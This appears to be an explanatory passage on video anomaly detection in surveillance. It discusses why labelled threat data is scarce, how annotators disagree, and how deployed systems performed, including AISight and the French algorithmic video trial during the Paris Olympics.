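Many definitions in these tests are only a word or a sentence, so the detector has to work out how to tell a harmful event from a harmless one that looks similar. *Beyond Hazard Resemblance* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives its system, CEAVAD, more of this information. CEAVAD has a fixed list of eight hazards, each with three descriptions of the hazard and three of harmless events that look like it. All eight hazards share two descriptions of ordinary activity.

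Each hazard also has a specification of what the camera should show over time. It lists an unsafe state and the event's onset, continuation, and end or harmless resolution. For a vehicle hazard, the onset is an impact or loss of control, the continuation is a dangerous path or wreckage, and the harmless resolution is controlled braking or parking. A car that swerves and then parks would therefore fit the harmless resolution rather than the hazard.

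CEAVAD divides a video into two-second intervals and compares each one with all the descriptions. It then gives a vision-language model the results, the specifications, and frames from before, during and after the interval. The model should accept a hazard only if three conditions hold: the event is visible in the interval, it is not normal for that place, and no harmless explanation adequately accounts for it. The second condition brings back something like a rarity definition. The system's score is the probability that the model assigns to "abnormal" rather than "normal".

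| Version | AUC on UCF-Crime | AUC on UBnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Same vision-language model without the comparisons | 0.806 | 0.704 |
| CEAVAD without the specifications over time | 0.843 | 0.740 |
| Full CEAVAD | 0.862 | 0.776 |

The specifications over time added 0.019 on one collection and 0.035 on the other, less than the rest of the system contributed. Yin and colleagues also examined 96 normal intervals from UBnormal that closely resembled hazards. CEAVAD lowered their average probability of "abnormal" by 11.5 percentage points compared with the simple version. For 264 anomalous intervals that resembled hazards about as closely, it raised the average by 0.9 points. A guard would want this kind of correction for a boxing match or a relay race. On UCF-Crime and XD-Violence, however, CEAVAD also tended to raise the scores of normal and anomalous intervals together.

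UBnormal's anomalies include running and jumping, so the figure of 0.776 measures agreement with labels that mix harmless and harmful events. We can't tell from it how well the system recognizes harm.

A station manager could write similar specifications for platform 2. For a fall, the unsafe state would be a person on the rails, the onset would be the moment they leave the platform edge, and the harmless lookalike would be an engineer in protective clothing while no trains are running. This specification does not depend on how often people fall. However, Yin and colleagues did not test whether users can add their own hazards.

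The theft is harder to specify. It would begin with a hand entering someone else's pocket, and the harmless lookalike would be a passenger reaching for their own phone. In a crowd, the camera may not show whose pocket it is. CEAVAD treats an interval with too little visible evidence as normal, so even a precise description of theft would not help it catch this thief.

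## Why is there no labelled collection of threats to train on?

A station manager who cannot describe a theft precisely could show the software examples instead. With thousands of clips labelled harmful or harmless, a developer could train an ordinary classifier to estimate the probability of harm without using rarity as a stand-in. UCF-Crime makes this possible for certain crimes and accidents, but no collection covers threats in general.

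### Too few cases

Terrorism is an extreme example of a threat with too few past cases to train on. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, some US officials hoped to find the next plot by searching records of travel, purchases and phone calls for suspicious patterns. *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006) argued that past attacks could not show which patterns to look for. Retailers can study millions of past purchases, and companies that look for card fraud have many thousands of known cases a year. But major terrorist incidents happened only once or twice every few years, and the attackers planned and carried out each one differently.

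Without examples of threats, an agency could instead investigate anyone whose behavior is unusual. Jonas and Harper argue that everyone is an outlier in some respect, and that terrorists could defeat this method by acting as normally as possible. They conclude that the method could be worse than searching at random, which is consistent with El-Yaniv and Nisenson's result about an offender who knows the detector's rule.

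They also calculate that if a test with 99% accuracy had screened 300 million Americans for the 19 hijackers, it would have flagged about 3 million innocent people, or roughly 160,000 for each hijacker.

Their one real example is harder to interpret. Soon after the attacks, Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint, searched for people with characteristics that he associated with terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. He listed the 1,200 people he considered the biggest threats, and five of them were hijackers. Hijackers were about 66,000 times as common on the list as in the whole population, and investigators can check 1,200 people. But Jonas and Harper count the list as a failure because more than 99% of the people on it had nothing to do with the attacks. Their stronger objection is that Asher already knew who had attacked and how, so we can't tell from his list how well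 the same profile would have worked on the next plot.

In testimony to a US Senate hearing, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, Taipale (2007) suggested two ways to work around the shortage of examples. Analysts could model more common activities that precede an attack, such as identity theft, weapons purchases and visits to training camps, and then combine the models. They could also learn from "red teams", who plan imaginary attacks using what is known about real ones.

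Labels are available for the first proposal, because police record many identity thefts. But most identity thieves are not terrorists, and estimating how often a combination of activities leads to an attack requires data on attacks. Taipale gave no measured results. In written answers after the same hearing, Harper (2007) said that secrecy made it difficult to tell which government programs used data mining or whether it was effective.

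Scarcity does much less to explain the lack of labelled footage of everyday harms. There were more than 10,000 assaults on the British mainline in a single year, which would be plenty of examples if someone had the footage. But the assaults would be hard to find in it. For *Patterns of saliency and semantic features distinguish gaze of expert and novice* (Peng, Burling and colleagues, 2024), four paid assistants screened more than 800 hours of British street footage for moments that led to violence. The final experiment used nine such clips, each 16 seconds long. The assistants may have found more fights, since each clip also needed harmless scenes to match it.

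A shortage of cases also makes a detector hard to test. If only ten attacks of some kind are known, a detector that misses a quarter of such attacks still has about a 6% chance of catching all ten (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056).

### An incomplete list

A training collection can be useful even though nobody can list every kind of harm in advance. Zhu and colleagues found that a detector trained on one kind of crime or accident can also recognize others. An incomplete collection is a serious problem only for harms, such as a gas leak, that share no visible features with the ones it includes.

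### Hidden intent

People disagree about how to label some harms even when they have the clip. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Metrics and Benchmarks of Video Anomaly Detection*, asked new annotators to assign a category to every anomalous video in UCF-Crime. The annotators judged at least 30% of the videos in each of the original stealing, shoplifting and burglary categories to be normal.

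Liu and colleagues explain that the label often depends on information outside the video. When someone takes a T-shirt from a shop display, an annotator who does not know which people are staff cannot tell a shoplifter from an employee. The original labellers may have known more, for example from a title or news report that accompanied the clip, so their labels could be correct even though the evidence is not on screen. Liu and colleagues excluded the three categories when they compared detectors on UCF-Crime.

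This problem is harder to solve than scarcity, because more clips of the same kind would not help. The theft on platform 2 presents the same problem if the camera shows only an arm moving between two coats.

### Disagreement between annotators

Liu and colleagues also measured how well people agree about when an anomaly occurs. New annotators marked the anomalous frames in the anomalous test videos of three collections, following the original papers' criteria. Each collection then had four sets of labels, including the original.

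They measured agreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Suppose two people each mark 100 of 1,000 frames as anomalous, and 55 frames are marked by both. They agree on 910 frames, or 91%. But people marking frames at random at that rate would agree on 82%, so kappa is only 0.5.

| | UCF-Crime | XD-Violence | MSAD |
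|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa over all four sets of labels | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Typical spread in start times | 0.50 s | 0.44 s | 0.27 s |
| Typical spread in end times | 5.84 s | 1.50 s | 0.83 s |

The spread is the median standard deviation across annotators. Annotators mostly agreed on when an event began, but differed over whether to include the aftermath and whether to mark the whole event or only its most striking moments. They were working on videos that already counted as anomalous, so the kappa values are weak evidence of whether people agree on what is harmful.

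These differences can still change which detector ranks first. With the original UCF-Crime labels, GlanceVAD had the highest AUC of ten detectors, at 0.937. When Liu and colleagues averaged each detector's AUC over the four sets of labels, GlanceVAD's average was 0.906, behind two detectors with 0.913 and 0.912.

People disagree more deeply when they apply different standards to the same act. The HuVAD collection was filmed by seven cameras in a real community space, one of which recorded security staff in training. Simulated fights in that camera's footage are labelled as normal, which suits someone looking for real fights but not someone looking for every punch. A written definition can settle many such cases for one site, but the labels may be wrong for another.

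### What gets filmed, noticed and kept

A harmful event can enter a collection only if a camera films it, someone notices it and someone keeps the recording. Let r(x) be the probability that all of this happens to a harmful event with features x. The harmful events themselves have density q(x), but those in the collection have a density proportional to

r(x) q(x).

The collection is smaller than it could be but still representative if r(x) is the same for every event, which is unlikely at a station. A fight attracts attention at once, while the victim of a pickpocket may not notice until they get home. If the station deletes footage after a few weeks, the clip may be gone before anyone asks for it.

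The earlier example of a million station visits included 28 harmful fights and 150 thefts from people in close contact. Suppose staff notice and save footage of 90% of the fights and 4% of the thefts. The collection will contain about 25 fights and 6 thefts, so fights will look about four times as common as thefts, even though thefts actually happen more than five times as often.

The 6 thefts will also be unrepresentative, because mostly clumsy thieves will have committed them. If the developer uses the remaining footage as examples of harmless behavior, the other 144 thefts will make the classifier worse, because it will be trained on 6 clips in which a thief's movements are labelled harmful and 144 in which much the same movements are labelled harmless.

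The percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain because measuring how many thefts go unnoticed would require finding those thefts.

### Can observers predict harm?

If recorded outcomes are incomplete, professional CCTV observers might be able to supply labels from behavior alone. In *What happens next?*, Troscianko, Holmes and colleagues (2004) tested whether observers could foresee trouble in real footage from British towns and cities. Of the 100 scenes, 18 led to fights or vandalism, 18 closely resembled those but led to no crime, and 64 were ordinary. Fifty professional observers and fifty other people rated what would happen next on a six-point scale.

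Both groups could distinguish the scenes that led to crime from the ordinary ones and from the lookalikes, and gestures and body position were especially useful. The professionals did no better than the untrained observers. Crundall and Eyre-Jackson report in *Predicting criminal incidents on the basis of non-verbal behaviour* that the professionals correctly classified 69.5% of the lookalikes and scenes that led to crime, and the untrained observers 72%.

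That is well above chance, but labels of this quality would be poor training data for rare events. If an observer is right 70% of the time about both kinds of clip, and one clip in 1,000 leads to a crime, only about one in 430 of the clips they mark as criminal will lead to one. The real proportion should be higher, because most scenes are easier to dismiss than the lookalikes.

Other results are mixed. In a smaller study that Crundall and Eyre-Jackson describe, 12 camera operators classified 55.5% of 24 clips correctly and 12 other people 46.5%, which is close to guessing. Peng and colleagues cite another experiment in which operators predicted harmful intent better than novices did.

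Crundall and Eyre-Jackson suspected that earlier studies had hidden the benefit of experience by freezing the last frame on the screen, which gave novices time to find a raised fist that an expert would have spotted immediately. To test this, they showed 20 clips from Nottingham to 30 police officers and 30 members of the public. Half the clips ended just before an assault, a theft or criminal damage. For some participants the last frame stayed on screen for three seconds, and for others the screen went black.

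Participants were right about 73% of the crime clips and 65% of the others. The police seemed better at telling the two apart when the screen went black, but the evidence for this was marginal. There was clearer evidence that police officers were more willing to predict a crime, whether or not one followed. Crundall and Eyre-Jackson suggest that officers may see more crimes in their work, or may have learned that missing a crime is worse than a false alarm. Either would be a sensible reason for an officer to lean towards predicting a crime, but labels from police officers would then reflect their view of how many false alarms are acceptable, and a detector trained on those labels would learn it too.

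Agreement between experts does not solve this problem. In *Suspiciousness perception in dynamic scenes* (Howard, Troscianko and colleagues, 2013), 11 trained operators and 33 students pushed a joystick forward whenever events in street footage seemed suspicious. The two groups gave similar ratings on average, but the operators' ratings were closer to one another. Part of this difference may come from measuring the spread as a range, which tends to be wider in a larger group. Howard and colleagues did not compare the ratings with any later crime, so the operators' shared idea of what is suspicious could be accurate or mistaken.

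In the prediction experiments, the correct labels came from the rest of the recording. A researcher can label a clip as leading to a fight just by watching the next few seconds. This would often fail for a theft, because the next few seconds may show two people walking away.

### Behavior that is hard to explain

Observers might find it easier to judge whether someone's behavior makes sense. Dee and Hogg built a detector around this idea in *Detecting inexplicable behaviour*. It treats the exits from a scene as people's possible goals. In every frame, it checks whether a person is heading towards each exit, either directly or around one or two obstacles. It adds a penalty when the person turns away from an exit they could have been heading for. The score is the total penalty for the exit that best explains the whole route, divided by the number of frames.

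This is neither a rarity definition nor a threat definition. Someone can take a route nobody has taken before and still get a low score if it leads sensibly to an exit.

Dee and Hogg asked volunteers to imagine they were security guards and rate from one to five how interesting each person's or vehicle's behavior was. Seven volunteers rated 269 routes through a car park, nearly all of them taken by ordinary people and vehicles. Another 12 rated 23 routes that actors had taken through a foyer. The rank correlation between the detector's scores and the volunteers' average ratings was 0.35 in the car park and 0.64 in the foyer, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

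The detector therefore captured part of what people find interesting, which is not the same as what is harmful. Volunteers rated an ambulance as interesting just because it was an ambulance. On platform 2, the man filming his daughter would probably get a low score if he was moving steadily towards an exit, because the software records where he goes but not which way he faces. The thief boards the train like everyone else, so his path would not raise his score.

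### Substitutes for threat data

Developers who lack labelled threats often train on something else. Each substitute brings in its own definition.

| Training material | What the detector learns to treat as a threat |
|---|---|
| Clips from the web | Crimes and accidents that someone filmed and posted |
| Acted or animated scenes | What the people who made the scenes think threats look like |
| Unrelated images | Anything outside the normal category |
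| Large pretrained models | What people describe as dangerous in text and captions |
| Operators' feedback | Alerts that an operator confirms |

Web clips show real harm, but seldom show the same place on an uneventful day. If the only gas station in a collection is one where a van explodes, a detector may learn that gas stations are dangerous. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this problem with ShanghaiTech, which has normal and anomalous video from 13 camera views. They trained a detector on only normal video from six views and only anomalous video from four others. Its AUC was 0.95 on the remaining three views, but fell to 0.16 when they tested it on anomalous video from the first six views and normal video from the other four, because it was mostly recognizing places.

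To check whether a larger collection prevents this, Liu and colleagues took still frames from the crime videos in UCF-Crime's training set and used a video generator to make 100 clips of normal activity in the same places. Six weakly supervised detectors had false-alarm rates between 0.5% and 13% on the original test videos, and between 18% and 100% on the generated clips. Flaws in the generated video may have caused some of these alarms, although the team checked the clips for visible flaws. One detector's false-alarm rate fell from 18% to 14% when its training labels also showed when each anomaly occurred.

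**Acted and animated scenes.** Film-makers can stage scenes in the same place with and without a threat, which solves the problem of the gas station. But Liu and colleagues note that acted collections are small and lack severe events such as explosions, and that animation looks different from real video. Actors may also make subtle behavior, such as pickpocketing, too obvious. Dee and Hogg's detector agreed with volunteers much better on the acted routes than on the mostly real ones, although the places and volunteers also differed.

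In 2020, *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* reported that unrelated photographs can substitute for examples of anomalies in training. The task was to recognize one category, such as a particular kind of animal or object, as normal and 29 others as anomalous. The training data consisted of normal photographs and random photographs from categories outside the test. With only 64 random photographs, an ordinary classifier beat the best earlier method, which had an average AUC of 0.857. With a large supply of them, it reached 0.977.

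This result weakens the argument from scarcity, since a few stand-in examples were enough. But the result probably depends on how different the categories were. Blurring the random photographs quickly made them less useful, which suggests that the classifier relied on fine detail. Random photographs can teach a network how a strawberry differs from everything else, but not how a theft differs from boarding a train. The paper does not present the method as a general solution and recommends harder tests.

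Large pretrained models have learned from so many images and descriptions that they can recognize a fight without a labelled surveillance collection. Liu and colleagues tested LAVAD, which uses such models with no further training. Averaged over the annotators' labels, its AUC was 0.842 on UCF-Crime and 0.859 on XD-Violence. The best weakly supervised detectors reached 0.913 and 0.952. Pretraining can therefore replace much of the labelled data for harms that people often name and photograph. It is less likely to help with harms that are hard to see, because the people who wrote the descriptions could not see them either.

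**Operators' feedback.** A station could also collect labels while its detector is running. Yao, Noghre and colleagues (2025), in *ALFred*, tested a version of this called active learning, using recordings from HuVAD:

1. A detector trained elsewhere scores new video of people's movements and divides it into normal and anomalous.
2. A person reviews what it flagged and marks each alert as correct or false.
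3. The false alarms join the normal training data, along with everything the detector did not flag.
4. The detector trains again, and the developers adjust its threshold using a separate set of labelled examples.

HuVAD's labels stood in for the reviewer, so the test assumed that reviewers never make mistakes. Even with feedback, the three detectors in the test missed 25% to 41% of the anomalous movements and flagged 31% to 40% of the normal ones. Compared with training on all the new video, feedback reduced the false alarm rate of one of the detectors, TSGAD, from 38% to 31% but raised its miss rate from 39% to 41%. Fewer than 1% of the movements in the new video were anomalous, so fewer than 2% of TSGAD's alerts would be correct with feedback.

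The third step repeats the problem of unnoticed thefts. Nobody reviews what the detector did not flag, so every threat it misses becomes another example of normal behavior. Yao and colleagues accept this because such cases are a small part of the data, and suggest that the noise may even make the model more robust. That is reasonable if the misses are random, but if the detector misses nearly all thefts, the feedback will keep training it to treat theft as normal.

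A reviewer could also check a random sample of unflagged video, but this takes a lot of work when threats are rare. With 150 thefts in a million station visits, a sample of 10,000 visits would contain one or two, and the reviewer would still have to recognize them.

### Where good labels exist

Labels are much easier to obtain for a fire, a fall or an open fight. Flames, a person on the rails and punches are visible in the recording, so an annotator does not need to know what anyone was thinking. Most people also agree that these events matter. Staff tend to notice them, so someone is more likely to save the footage.

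The labels are most reliable when they describe only what happened, not why. An annotator can label a fire from the flames, but calling it arson requires knowing that someone lit it on purpose. A fall is visible even when the camera doesn't show whether the person was pushed. Fights are harder to label, because friends fight in play and security staff fight in training.

Payment fraud can be labelled even when intent is invisible. A fraudulent purchase may look exactly like an honest one when it happens, but the cardholder later sees it on a statement, knows they didn't make it, and has a financial reason to report it. The bank can then attach the complaint to the exact transaction. Banks also keep records of honest purchases, so developers have both kinds of example from the same system.

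Payment fraud labels have errors too. Some customers overlook small thefts, and others report their own purchases as fraud because they forgot them or are lying. If a bank blocks a payment, it may never learn whether it was fraudulent. Still, many thousands of confirmed cases a year are enough to train and test a detector.

A phone theft has some of the same advantages, since the owner knows that the phone is gone and often reports it. But a complaint to a bank comes with a transaction number, whereas a stolen phone has no link to particular footage, and the owner may not know when or where the theft happened. If they can narrow it down only to a 40-minute journey covered by ten cameras, someone has to search nearly seven hours of video for the theft, and may not recognize it.

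A station could create that link in some cases, for example by using the time the phone lost its connection. This would produce more theft labels, including some for thefts that no guard had noticed. But if another passenger's coat hides the thief's hand, a detector that uses only the video still cannot distinguish the theft from ordinary boarding, even if the clip is correctly labelled.

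## Do deployed systems look for unusual events or for listed ones?

Transit agencies and police forces bought video detectors before a labelled collection of threats was available. Some chose software that learns what each camera usually records and raises an alert when something differs, so it treats rare events as anomalies. Others list in advance the events that should raise an alert.

### Software that learns the scene

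By June 2012 San Francisco's transit agency, Muni, had hired Behavioral Recognition Systems, or BRS Labs, to watch its stations. METRO Magazine describes a five-year, $2 million contract to install the company's AISight software in 12 stations with 22 cameras each. SFBay (2012) reported that the cameras would observe a place for a couple of weeks to establish what was normal, then text staff about anything irregular. AISight would keep learning after that, which it would need to do because some harmless events are too infrequent to show up reliably in two weeks. An event that happens at random about once a month has a 63% chance of not happening in that time.

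AISight's selling point was that nobody had to list the events it should detect. Vision Systems Design's *Smart Software Secures Surveillance Systems* contrasts it with products that were expensive and limited because someone had to program them to identify specific objects and behaviors in certain scenes.

People described AISight as detecting either rare events or dangerous ones. Muni asked for alerts about "unusual behavioral activities or patterns" in bid documents quoted by Security Systems News, and Mass Transit's *Coming to a Transit Agency near You* described alerts for "unexpected activity". CBS News' *SF Muni Deploys Surveillance System That Spots Suspicious Activity* presented the same system as a way to thwart crime and terrorism. BRS Labs' chief science officer made the strongest claim, saying that the company was recognizing "a precursor pattern that may be associated with a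 crime that happens" (quoted in Honovich, 2017, *Lazy Venturebeat Reporting Touts BRS Labs For AI*).

The software learned only what was usual, so the last description would be true only if unusual movements often came before crimes. Users could have checked this by comparing the alerts with later crimes, but none seems to have published such a comparison, or a count of correct and false alerts. Honovich wrote in 2017 that BRS Labs was "long dead". Companies fail for many reasons, so we can't infer much from this about how well AISight worked.

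Avigilon, a camera maker owned by Motorola Solutions, makes more modest claims. Avigilon (2018) says its Unusual Motion Detection learns the typical activity in a scene without predefined rules and flags motion that differs from it. A second function, Unusual Activity Detection, recognizes people and vehicles and, according to an Avigilon factsheet, flags anomalous speed and location. On platform 2, this second function should therefore react to the passenger on the track. It would probably ignore the thief, and perhaps also the man walking backwards if his route and pace were ordinary.

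The reseller Day Wireless describes using these functions to search recordings, by reducing a long timeline to the periods with unusual activity. A person then reviews the footage selected for its rarity, and a false alert wastes only a few seconds of the viewer's time. Avigilon's users do not seem to have published results either.

### Eight events in a French decree

The best public evidence on systems that look for listed events comes from France. A law of May 2023, passed for the Paris Olympics and Paralympics, allowed police and transport operators to test detection software on surveillance video, but only to protect sporting, recreational and cultural events that were particularly exposed to terrorism or serious harm to people. In the footage, the software could look only for events that a decree had named because they were likely to "present or reveal" such risks. The law banned facial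 recognition, and the interior ministry chose products that stopped learning after delivery.

The law also created an evaluation committee (Comité d'évaluation), with lawmakers, other independent members, and representatives of the services using the software. The results below come from its 2025 report, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images*.

The words "present or reveal" cover both dangers and signs of danger. A fire is a danger whatever its cause, but an abandoned bag is dangerous only if its contents are. The decree's eight events are classified this way in the middle column of this table.

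| Listed event | Danger or sign of danger? | Performance in the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | Danger | Very poor; the software mistook headlights and lit signs for fires |
| Weapon | Danger, unless police or soldiers are carrying it | Uneven; at first, outstretched arms set it off |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Often a harm that has already happened | Very poor; the software once mistook a sidewalk for a person |
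| Too many people in one place | Danger | Mostly satisfactory |
| Crowd movement | Either | Too few cases to judge |
| Person or vehicle in a forbidden zone | Danger on a railway line, often only a sign elsewhere | Mostly satisfactory |
| Movement against the common direction | Danger for a car, usually only a sign for a pedestrian | Mostly satisfactory |
| Abandoned object | Sign | Uneven, with many false alerts |

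Officials based the list on an analysis that ranked risks by likelihood and consequences, which is close to ranking by expected harm. This helps explain why the list includes abandoned objects. Even a harmless bag can delay a crowd of spectators while bomb-disposal staff examine it.

The system still relied partly on rarity, even with a list of events. The "common" direction is the one most people take, and operators had to observe how crowded a place usually was before they could choose a sensible threshold for "too many people".

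The software did best where it only had to compare someone's position or movement with a line or direction that an operator had set. It did worst with fires and falls, although people find these easy to label. Wintics, which supplied the Paris police, had acknowledged from the start that its product was weak at detecting fallen people. These results cover two companies' products in 2024, so they do not show that fires and falls are inherently hard to detect.

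### Correct alerts that nobody needed

RATP, which runs the Paris metro, used the software in 48 stations during the Olympics and Paralympics. Its staff checked each alert and passed on those that might need a response. These are the figures for the Olympics:

| Listed event | Correct alerts | False alerts | Operationally useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a forbidden zone | 1,222 | 324 | 11 |
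| Too many people in one place | 305 | 41 | 1 |
| Abandoned object | 42 | 151 | 2 |
| Total | 1,569 | 516 | 14 |

About 75% of the alerts were correct, meaning the listed event had happened. Only 14 of the 2,085 alerts (0.7%) were useful enough to pass to the security control room.

The Comité d'évaluation calls the other correct alerts operational false positives. One example is an alert triggered by a maintenance worker in a zone closed to the public. The software has detected what the operator asked for, but the alert requires no action. A rarity detector has the same problem when it flags the man walking backwards, although the worker, unlike him, may be there every day.

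Some of the other correct alerts may have been for real problems, because so many police officers and station staff were on duty during the Games that someone was often already dealing with the problem when the alert arrived. The Paris police reported a higher share of useful alerts. During the Paralympics, 55 of their 431 detections, or 13%, led the command room to take some action. But the committee credits the software with only one police intervention on the ground, after someone entered a closed area at the rowing venue in Vaires-sur-Marne.

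Some listed events, such as abandoned objects, are common. The national railway, SNCF, sets up a security perimeter around an average of 14,000 abandoned objects a year. During the Olympics, its software raised 270 alerts for them, of which 168 were false. Of the 102 correct alerts, 81 were for maintenance equipment such as buckets and cleaning machines, and SNCF considered the other 21 relevant.

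Station furniture caused 94 of the false alerts. Furniture and maintenance equipment together accounted for 175 of the 270 alerts, or 65%. Software that had learned each camera's usual scene could probably have avoided many of these alerts, but not all, because staff had added some of the furniture at the Gare du Nord for the Games, and it would have been unusual at first. The two designs may therefore work better together than either does alone.

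### What the alerts cannot show

These figures count only alerts, so they don't show how many listed events the software missed. Measuring that requires people to watch the same video independently, or to stage events such as leaving a bag. The Comité d'évaluation asked for both kinds of test, but operators rarely ran them. SNCF compared its alerts with incident reports and found no missed event of the kinds it was looking for, on the cameras and dates in the trial. This is weak evidence that the software missed nothing, because staff report only what they notice.

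A camera can also be in the wrong place. When SNCF investigated crowding at the Gare de Lyon on July 30, 2024, it found that none of the cameras set up to detect excessive density could have detected the crowding from what they recorded.

Operators also chose thresholds that kept the number of alerts low. RATP set the software to report crowd movements only above a high speed, and it received no alerts of this kind during the Olympics. This may mean that no crowd moved dangerously or that the threshold was too high. At the Cannes film festival, there were no density alerts with the threshold set at more than five people per square metre.

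### Harms outside the list

The French law is meant to prevent serious harm to people, but assault is not one of the eight events. RATP's staff asked for the software to detect fights, and SNCF's video operators wanted violence and property damage added. Without these additions, a fight could raise an alert only indirectly, for example if someone fell or the crowd scattered, and the software did not detect falls reliably.

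On platform 2, the fainting passenger would probably trigger an alert for being in a forbidden zone, even if the software failed to recognize the fall. The commuters might trigger one for crowd density. The theft would not trigger any, because it matches nothing on the list. RATP suggested that density alerts could help identify where pickpockets work, but apparently nobody used them for this.

French shops already use software that looks for shoplifters' gestures, although its legal position is weak. France's data protection authority found that one such product, made by Veesion, did not comply with the law. In June 2024 a judge at the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, rejected the company's urgent challenge to that finding.

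The law also limits the purposes for which police can use the software to look for a listed event. During the Olympics, fibre-optic cables near the Château de Vincennes were damaged on three nights. The Paris police considered using the software's forbidden-zone function to detect who approached the cables at night. But the law allowed them to use the software only to protect events, and the paperwork would have taken too long. People reviewed ordinary recordings instead and found that a beech marten, a small relative of the weasel, had caused the damage.

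A user who can write definitions in plain language could add a missing harm to the list more quickly, but still has to think of it first. Software that learns what is normal for a scene might have flagged an animal at the cables without anyone thinking of martens, unless martens came every night and the software had learned to treat them as normal.

### Extension to 2030

The first French experiment ended on March 31, 2025. Parliament had voted to extend it in a law on transport security. But the Constitutional Council ruled that the extension had no link to the original bill, as La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital-rights group that opposes the technology, noted in a submission to the Council. A March 2026 law on the 2030 Olympics revived the scheme. It was due to end on December 31, 2027, according to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

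La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) reports that a broader security law has since extended the scheme to 2030. The Constitutional Council upheld nearly all of the law in the summer of 2026. The law also allows the software around buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious harm, even when no event is taking place. Officials can authorize its use for up to three months at a time, instead of one, and renew the authorization for as long as the threat persists. As of September 2026, the government had not yet published the list of places.

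La Quadrature du Net calls this a strategy of small steps, in which an experiment gradually becomes permanent. The government replied, in its amendment in the Assemblée nationale, that the purposes remained strictly the same.

Longer use could produce better evidence. The Comité d'évaluation found that the software became more useful as operators learned to adjust it, and that it helped most where few staff were present. But unless someone looks for missed events, three months of alerts will not reveal them any better than three weeks did. La Quadrature du Net points out that it is unclear whether the committee will continue.

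### Singling people out for being unusual

Civil-liberties groups have other objections besides false alerts. *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance* (Stanley, 2019), written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), examined video analytics. According to the NZ Herald, the ACLU was particularly concerned about anomaly detection, which can single out a person for unusual or deviant behavior.

This criticism applies even if a rarity detector works perfectly. The man walking backwards is unusual, so a more accurate detector would flag him more reliably. It would also repeatedly flag people whose bodies or habits differ from the majority's, as happened to the wheelchair users in the example of a million station visits.

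Sellers and operators reply that an alert is only a prompt for a person to look. Day Wireless says that users can verify an event before deciding how to respond. The French law requires human control, and an alert alone cannot justify a prosecution or a decision about anyone. France's national human rights commission doubts that this is enough, because people tend to follow a computer's recommendations.

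RATP's figures provide some evidence against that worry. Its staff passed on fewer than 1% of the alerts, so they were not simply doing what the software suggested. Alerts also rarely led to official reports of an offence. SNCF issued one, after someone entered a closed tunnel, and RATP issued none.

Whether a city can keep a promise to have a person review every alert depends on how many alerts there are. During the 13 days of the Cannes film festival, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alerts, and the city assigned one police officer per shift to review them. The officers dealt with 25,639, an average of one every 44 seconds around the clock, and left the other 31% unprocessed. None of the alerts they reviewed required anyone to intervene. The city later raised the alert thresholds, which made the workload more manageable.

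Review can stop a guard from questioning the man with the camera, but it can't prevent the extra attention, because someone has to watch him first. A list of events closely tied to danger reduces this problem but does not remove it. The French software sometimes mistook people who were sitting or standing still, particularly homeless people, for abandoned objects.
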